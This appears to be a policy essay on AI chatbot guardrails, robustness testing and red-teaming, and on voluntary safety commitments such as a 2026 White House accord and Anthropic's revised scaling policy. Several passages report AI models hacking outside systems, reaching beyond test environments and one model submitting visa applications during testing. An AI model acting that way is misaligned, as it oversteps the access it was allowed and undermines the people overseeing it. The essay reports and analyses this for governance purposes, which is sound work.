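# Voluntary AI Content Guardrails and the Case For and Against Mandatory Robustness Testing

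## What content guardrails and robustness tests are

A content guardrail is any measure that stops an AI chatbot from producing certain material, or that steers its answer. Because of guardrails, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude decline to help build a bomb and point a person in despair to a crisis line. Some guardrails are built into the model, the program that generates the text, and others are added around it. Companies mostly decide for themselves what their chatbots refuse and how hard to test those refusals before release. The law could require the tests, or go further and set a level of reliability that a chatbot must reach. Whether it should do either is partly an engineering question and partly a political one.

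### The layers of a guardrail

A guardrail begins as a written rule for users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use its services for promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm, developing weapons, sexualising children, or fraud and election interference. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has similar but more detailed prohibitions, and treats asking for methods of self-harm as a breach. These policies are legally enforceable. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that violating a usage policy also violates the terms of service, and that the company can respond by closing the account or going to court.

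Rules for users don't by themselves change a chatbot's output, so companies also write rules for how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, since amended) gives every instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules are at the top, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override them. Guidelines are at the bottom and can be overridden by context, so a user who asks for a pirate voice implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, but the models may not always follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior.

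Suppose an adult tells a chatbot they have lost their job and cannot pay the rent, and then asks where to buy an ordinary household item that they could use to hurt themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec works through a similar case. The question is routine on its own, but after what the person has just said, it could mean they are at risk of self-harm.

Training shapes a model's replies before anyone uses it. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic said it rewards the model for appropriate answers during reinforcement learning, and judges what is appropriate from people's feedback and its own idea of Claude's character. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language instead. Older safety training mostly taught models either to comply or to refuse, which works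 badly when the purpose of a question is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a holiday show or building an explosive. Under the newer method, "safe completion", the model learns to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, which may mean giving a general answer without the dangerous detail.

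The next guardrail is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places in front of every conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, covers the job-loss case almost exactly. If someone mentions distress and asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude should withhold it and "instead address the underlying emotional distress". Outsiders can read that prompt, but the blogger Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic adds further instructions depending on which features are switched on, and that the published page leaves them out.

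Filters run alongside the conversation. Most are classifiers, AI models that flag a particular kind of content. OpenAI scans prompts, replies and uploaded files, and typically either warns the user or blocks the reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a subtler option, in which instructions are added to the system prompt mid-conversation when a classifier flags something. If the classifier for self-harm is triggered on Claude's website, the user sees a banner with crisis helplines or a short safety plan. A filter that sees only one message will miss a good deal, though. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", brief notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one, for a limited time and only where the concern is serious.

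The last layer is action against accounts. Anthropic may warn users or throttle, suspend or terminate their access, and OpenAI revokes access when it detects people trying to use its tools to plan violence. A ban would be a poor response to the person who has lost their job, even though asking for methods breaks the written policy. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature for such cases, which lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance. If the monitoring system flags a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, and trained staff review the conversation. They can then have a short notice sent to the contact, without any of the chat's contents. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

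A good response in this example therefore does more than refuse. OpenAI's Model Spec gives several wrong replies to a user who talks about suicide. One changes the subject, and another says the chatbot isn't a therapist and moves straight to a hotline number. The correct reply also includes a hotline number, but it first acknowledges what the person is going through. A tester who only counted refusals, or searched the replies for a phone number, would misjudge some of them. A chatbot can also make the opposite error, over-refusal, by turning away a harmless or useful request, such as a question about research on suicide prevention.

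### Robustness and the tests for it

Robustness is the degree to which a guardrail keeps working under unusual, prolonged or hostile use. A guardrail that works on a blunt question may still fail late in a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The definition also covers use that isn't an attack, such as a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot for six hours.

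In red-teaming, authorised testers deliberately try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the failures. The term comes from security work, where a red team plays the part of an adversary. AI researchers often use it more loosely, and Longpre and colleagues include outsiders who probe released chatbots without the company's explicit consent. These outsiders risk losing the accounts their work depends on, because OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic forbids attempts to get around its guardrails without prior authorisation.

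Red-teaming searches for failures that the company can repair, but it does not show how often the guardrail fails. A robustness test is a repeatable test that measures this under stated conditions. Its main result is the failure rate, the share of attempts in which the chatbot gives an answer it should not.

A model's failure rate depends on how it is tested. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of test conversations with several turns. The failure rates were therefore 1.4% and 14%, although the two tests also differed in the severity of their cases. Anthropic ran both without the system prompt to see the model's own tendencies, so the figures describe the training layer and leave out the rest of the product. In later tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found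 that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's behaviour on its website. A law that sets a failure rate would have to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the chatbot that people actually use.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, proposes a procedure for evaluating guardrails in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer first turns a rule about users into a requirement for the guardrail. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer then lists its safeguards and gathers evidence that they work from red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks, preferably with outsiders involved. It also plans how to repeat the assessment, since people find new ways around guardrails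 after release, and judges whether the evidence is good enough. Each developer states its own requirements, and the institute does not supply a pass mark.

Capability tests, unlike robustness tests, measure what a model can do without guardrails. By Anthropic's account, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, and so the same underlying capability, but have different guardrails. Fable, the public version, has extra safety measures around knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. Mythos lacks those measures and is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) likewise lists capability evaluations, safety evaluations and red-teaming separately. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) names safeguards as a field of testing alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry.

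The two kinds of test are related. A model with little knowledge of biology poses little danger even if its guardrails are weak, but the same guardrails on a much more capable model could be a serious problem. For self-harm, capability hardly matters, since any current chatbot is capable enough to do harm.

Ordinary quality checks measure whether answers to typical requests are accurate, useful or fair. To check for political bias, for example, Anthropic asks questions from opposing viewpoints and compares the replies for accuracy and completeness. A chatbot can do very well on these checks and still fail a robustness test, which deliberately includes unusual and hostile requests.

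### Two classes of harm

Guardrails deal with two classes of harm that legislators have tended to handle in separate laws. Everyday content harms include self-harm advice, sexual content involving minors, and disinformation. Catastrophic misuse means help with weapons or major cyberattacks. The companies' rules for users separate the two less sharply than their internal arrangements do. OpenAI's rules put self-harm and weapons development in the same list, but the company has a separate Preparedness Framework for the risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and uses its Model Spec for behaviour across the wide range of ordinary requests. Anthropic checks its models against its usage policy on subjects such as self-harm and child exploitation. For cyber harm and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it also runs "uplift" tests with governments and private companies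 to measure how much a model would add to an attacker's capabilities.

It makes sense to keep the classes apart because the same failure rate means different things for each. Everyday harms arise in normal use and usually affect one person at a time, often the user, though disinformation mostly harms other people. Catastrophic misuse requires someone with the intent and the means to cause harm. It should be very rare, but a single success could be enough. If a chatbot mishandles one in a thousand conversations with people in crisis, a million such conversations produce about a thousand bad answers. An attacker needs only one answer, and can keep trying until the company notices.

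The correct answer also differs by case. A model should refuse to help with a nerve agent, and a curt refusal does no harm there, but the same reply would fail someone in despair.

The boundary is not always clear. Malicious code can be used for petty fraud or an attack on a power grid, and a filter may have no way to distinguish the two from the request. Within the everyday class, some guardrails also depend on the user's age. OpenAI directs users it identifies as under 18 to a more restricted version of ChatGPT, with less graphic content and less sexual or violent roleplay. Anthropic bars minors from its Claude website and disables accounts it confirms belong to them.

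### The argument for a mandate

The case for making companies test their guardrails by law rests on four premises:

1. Voluntary measures fall short.
2. Tests can tell strong guardrails from weak ones.
3. A legal duty would improve guardrails more than the alternatives would.
4. The costs to competition and free speech are acceptable.

The argument needs all four, but a person can accept or reject each of them separately, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

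Whether voluntary measures fall short depends on what companies do when no law compels them. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues complained that no company provided reproducible evaluations of how well its protections worked. Figures like Anthropic's on self-harm are an improvement, but the company designed the test, and its own models did much of the grading. Anyone who finds such voluntary efforts adequate will see no need for a mandate, even if the required tests are good.

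A law that requires guardrails to reach a score needs tests that can rank them reliably, but less reliable tests can be enough for a law that only obliges companies to test and fix what they find. Andrew Eichen of Luminos.Law, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that regulators turn to red-teaming because the output of generative models is hard to assess with numbers. A government can instead list the outcomes it most wants to avoid and have independent testers look for them. If Eichen is right, governments have reason to require testing but to be wary of requiring a score.

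Someone could also believe that companies are careless and that tests are informative, and still prefer a different remedy. Lawsuits after the fact might put more pressure on companies than a testing rule that they learn to satisfy on paper. Publishing test results might let customers apply that pressure. Evidence that guardrails are bad today is not enough to show that a legal duty to test would do more than these alternatives.

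The drawbacks of mandatory testing are partly a matter of evidence, such as how much a test programme would cost a small developer, and partly a matter of values. People who agree on every failure rate can still disagree about how far a government should influence what a chatbot will discuss. Their views may also depend on the type of harm. Someone might well support compulsory tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons but oppose them for disinformation, where the state would have to decide which political claims are false.

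## What makes a safeguard voluntary

Companies and governments call very different arrangements voluntary. OpenAI can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. Six AI companies also made voluntary promises at the White House in September 2026, but officials have since attached dates to them and warned the industry that some failures "will not be tolerated". A voluntary commitment is a company's promise about safety that no law obliges it to make. How much freedom the company keeps afterwards depends on four questions:

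1. Who writes the rule?
2. Who can change it?
3. Who checks whether the company follows it?
4. What follows a breach?

A safeguard is fully voluntary if the company writes the rule, can change it alone, checks its own compliance, and faces no consequences for breaking it. A statute enforced by a regulator is at the other extreme. Many arrangements fall in between, and one can resemble a law in one of these respects and not at all in another.

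### Rules that companies write for themselves

The obligations in a usage policy fall on users. OpenAI writes and enforces its own policy and can change it. If a chatbot gives self-harm instructions to someone who asked for them, that person may have broken the policy while the company has not.

A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, places obligations on the company itself. The developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the protections it will have in place before it releases a model that has them. The company still controls the text. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. The clause is defensible, since one company's restraint may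 do little good if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model anyway, but it also lets the least careful competitor influence how strict the requirements are.

Some laws now build on these private rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it lets them decide much of the framework's content. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it helps companies show that they comply with a binding law.

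### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The published text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, includes a promise of internal and external red-teaming for misuse, risks to society and national security concerns such as biological and cyber capabilities. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No one was responsible for checking compliance, although researchers later scored it, and breaches carried no penalty. The Biden administration, which had negotiated the commitments, left office in January 2025 with no federal regulation in place to replace them.

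The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are stricter in their wording. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could comply with the text by setting them so high that no model would reach them. Home governments contribute "as appropriate", and a company has to explain only "how, if at all" outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

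Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

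### The White House accord of September 2026

The American government had its own agreement by then. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" from that day.) Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

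The text is about a page long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through it clause by clause. Each company commits itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
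2. **An internal checking team.** This team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company corrects what they find.

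The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws or regulations, but that they would carry them out regardless.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected the passage on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. Self-harm, sexual content and disinformation are not among the named areas. The list is open-ended, so a company could include them, but the wording does not require it to.

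The accord improves on a pure promise mainly by having an outside auditor do some of the checking. But the auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company could therefore set a weak standard for refusing requests about dangerous chemicals, for example, and still receive a clean report. In a financial audit, by contrast, the auditor compares the accounts with standards that the company did not write.

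The accord's text contains no penalty, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A moral obligation can have some force, since a company that breaks a public promise to the president may damage its reputation. But no court can order a company to keep a promise because it is morally binding, and the company decides how much embarrassment it will accept.

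### When the government sets a date

On 4 October, within days of the accord, Trump announced a task force to oversee it, called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that its heads would include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The task force soon told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, it did so because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The warning about what "will not be tolerated" dates from the same week and concerned late notification, inadequate correction and failure to take responsibility. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120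 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, noted that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) listed from the White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

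A company that misses the December deadline will not break any law, so the commitment is still voluntary. But the government has taken on some of the checking, and the consequences of a breach are harder to predict. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is an undersecretary in the Defense Department, which buys AI systems. The FTC chairman can investigate companies. Even without a threat from either official, a company can see the advantage of hiring an auditor on time. No deadline has passed yet, so it is unknown whether they would act against a company that missed one.

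There are also doubts about relying on the government to do the checking. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies also gave some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, gave $25 million together with his wife. This doesn't prove that officials will be lenient with the companies, but it is a reason to want rules that don't depend on the relationship between them.

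### Tests that a company may feel unable to refuse

Government testing of unreleased models began in the United States by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, access to major new models before and after release, although no statute required them to.

The Trump administration added a second route through an executive order of 2 June 2026 on models with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials would develop a classified test to decide which of these models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners"; an earlier plan would have allowed 90 days. Nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as Taft's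 *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* shows. Trump had been due to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

By the four questions, this is an odd sort of voluntary measure. The government writes the test, keeps it secret and can change it. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, pointed out that under the order developers would see the results only "as appropriate", officials had no deadline for responding, and a developer would have little means of contesting a designation. A developer can decline to take part, but Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggested that participation might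 prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

We therefore have to ask what happens if a company refuses a commitment as well as what happens if it breaches one. We can infer something about a company's priorities from its consent if it could have refused without loss, but much less if it risked losing government contracts or goodwill by refusing.

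In early August the administration presented a finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to it. The government did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on sources and press reports. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, though officials had not clearly defined either term. Submitted models stay in high-security environments during the review, and even the developer's staff may have limited access. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to be left out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

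The newsletter Transformer made a similar claim on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The article described the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and added in parentheses that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is wrong as a statement about the law, because the June order disclaims any licensing power. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) likewise reported that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

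The remark by Hashim and colleagues could be true as a description of practice. The best evidence would be a company holding back a model because officials objected, or companies routinely waiting for officials' consent. Hashim and colleagues gave no such example, and Nolan's account of the framework does not contain one. These sources do establish that companies submit to review under some pressure and on secret terms. This is much weaker than a rule that a model may not be released without consent, though a company that has just handed over its model may not feel much difference.

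### When breaking a promise is deception

Consumer law can penalize a company for breaking a promise it didn't have to make. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices. In 1998, when no general federal law required websites to have a privacy policy, the commission accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of misrepresenting how it used people's information.

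A claim about guardrails could lead to a similar case. If a company advertised that an outside auditor checks its chatbot's protections for teenagers, and there was no auditor, a regulator could show that the claim was false. A promise of "robust internal controls", the phrase in the White House accord, would be harder to challenge because people can disagree about what is robust. Missing a target isn't automatically deceptive if the company sincerely meant to meet it. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, but it risks a lawsuit if it ignores one that is still on its website.

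This makes published promises more trustworthy than private ones, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A company that says nothing about its testing faces less risk under deception law than one that describes its tests in detail. The law's effect also depends on whether anyone brings a case. On the day of the accord, Trump was asked about misuse of AI and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with it. Duball noted that he left out the FTC. The FTC's chairman now helps run the SI Force, so he oversees the companies' promises there and could sue over them as chairman.

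### The case for self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation start with the companies' expertise. Trump argued that it would be very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He has a point, because a developer's staff know how they trained the model and can see how people use it. But the accord itself relies on outside auditors who can understand the models well enough to judge the controls. Companies may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Expertise is a good reason to let companies help design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them alone decide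 what to do about a bad result.

Speed is a stronger argument for voluntary commitments. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change and "elusive" consensus had made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals obsolete. The companies signed the accord in late September and are due to have auditors by the end of December. Congress would first have to pass the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of those before it, and most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Critics can reply that hiring an auditor is the quick part, and that a promise made quickly is also easy to drop. Seven companies had already promised external red-teaming in July 2023, and more than three years later the SI Force is still setting dates for them to arrange outside scrutiny.

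Companies also want room to experiment. The accord prescribes no particular test, so Google and Anthropic can try different methods and improve them as models change, whereas a statute might lock in a method that soon becomes outdated. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety, and said the companies were also creating technology to make AI safer. The need for flexibility is a serious concern because testers are still working out how to measure guardrails. But other companies and the public can learn from an experiment only if they see the results. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a board committee, with no mention of publication, and the August testing framework is itself secret. After the framework launched, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know its contents.

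A voluntary commitment can cover companies in several countries without a treaty. The Seoul signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and no single legislature could have bound them all. Governments have come to favour the approach. The declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described as in line with the Trump administration's positions. But companies can also decline to join, and those most in need of a rule may be the least likely to sign. Those that sign bear costs that their rivals avoid. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

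Supporters of the accord disagreed about its purpose. Basu contrasted Sacks, who credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility", with Amodei, who called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also described it as a beginning. If Amodei and Zuckerberg are right, the accord could serve as a trial for legislation. A law with the same four layers would add little to what the six signatories have already promised, and it would extend the duty to companies that never signed. Opponents of such a law could still object that Congress would be mandating a method before anyone knows whether the audits work, which is a reason to publish the first audits.

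## Whether companies keep their safety promises

The outside auditors promised in the White House accord have not reported yet, so the fullest evidence on such promises comes from the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the 16 companies' public documents for proof that the companies had kept their promises. On average, the researchers found it for 53% of the items they checked.

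### How the companies scored

The eight commitments were too loosely worded to mark as kept or broken, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. Internal and external red-teaming, for example, are separate indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, which is not high for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little.

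OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers' cut-off date. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

The results for red-teaming, the promise closest to a duty to test, were worse than the overall average. Seven of the 16 companies (44%) showed that they did internal red-teaming, and eight (50%) showed that they used external red-teamers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the commitment, which range from biological weapons to discrimination. Six companies, including Apple and IBM, earned no points for red-teaming.

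The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. The average score was 17% in the study's abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in its tables, with ten at zero, because the software company Palantir has all three points in the tables. Watermarking of AI-made images and sound had the highest average, 92%, largely because many companies make neither and got the points automatically. The 53% overall average combines all these scores, so the red-teaming scores are a better guide to how companies treat promises about testing.

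### What a missing point means

A zero in the study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish reports, and some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

Amazon and Microsoft both scored zero for external red-teaming. But when Miller (2024) asked the original signatories about their progress for *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, both companies had said that they tested new systems internally and externally before release. A statement to a journalist isn't proof either, so more than a year after Amazon and Microsoft made this promise, we can't tell from these two sources whether they kept it.

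The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. A point for red-teaming shows only that some took place, not that the testers were thorough or that the company fixed what they found. The company might also have done the same tests without any promise to the White House.

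The study shows that, for nine of the 16 companies, the public could not confirm from the company's own documents that it did any internal red-teaming. It can't show how many promises companies broke. This lack of disclosure is a real but narrow failing in a promise meant to earn public trust, and a law that only required companies to publish their tests might fix it. Wang and colleagues similarly recommended that future commitments include precise wording, promises fitted to each company's business, and regular public reports.

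Some companies report on their own compliance. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic's web page, which matches each commitment to what the company has done, and OpenAI (2025) published an update on its commitments before the Paris summit. Such self-reports need checking. Salesforce, for example, took credit for a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

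### The 2026 scorecards

The newest large scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a company survey. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The three that failed were xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company scored above a B- for current harms, the category closest to everyday content guardrails, and two failed it.

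Unlike the Wang scores, these grades reflect the reviewers' own ideas of good practice, so a C+ doesn't mean that Anthropic kept two thirds of its promises. The reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Several of them are prominent critics of the industry. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The facts that the reviewers collected are more useful than the grades.

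The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had no published framework when the index was compiled, about 16 months after the deadline. The institute also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Unlike missing disclosure about red-teaming, a missing framework is good evidence of a broken promise, because publishing it was what the company had promised.

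xAI did publish a framework. But the reviewers found no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about release, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A company can meet a deadline for publishing a document without restricting itself much.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company that controls the wording of its own promise can change it before it becomes inconvenient. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. The original policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help with biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

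Anthropic loosened the details of its safety commitments twice in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of capability by the time it had developed models at the level below, because it said capabilities don't come neatly in levels. In May, it narrowed the security standard for its next level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a highly skilled employee who sets out to steal the model. Anthropic said that theft by the few employees capable of it contributed little to the risks in question. It first used that level of safeguards the same month. The reasoning may be sound, but an outside auditor would want to closely examine a requirement that a company relaxes just as it takes effect.

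The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **The thresholds were unclear.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
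- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others to adopt safeguards too. Instead, it found an "anti-regulatory political climate".
- **It could not meet the highest requirements alone.** For example, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, judged that the strongest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

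Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of what Anthropic had promised to do alone is now among its recommendations for the industry. The version in force since July argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

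Some promises now depend explicitly on competitors' progress and safeguards. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that could do the work of its research staff, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it promises to match or exceed those safeguards, and to delay if it has to. If neither condition holds, the company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, but it doesn't promise to.

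Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they were critical of the update at first but became more favourable. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use, including the filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, so the update did not weaken the guardrails users meet. The earlier pause commitment was also less firm than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In effect, Anthropic has moved from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were lax to looser requirements that it will tighten if rivals are strict or far behind.

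Williams and Freund thought it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. A promise to pause could also discourage honesty, because a company that must stop at a threshold has a reason to decide it hasn't reached it. In place of the commitment, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. But it also sets the goals and chooses what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. The blogger thezvi was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently.

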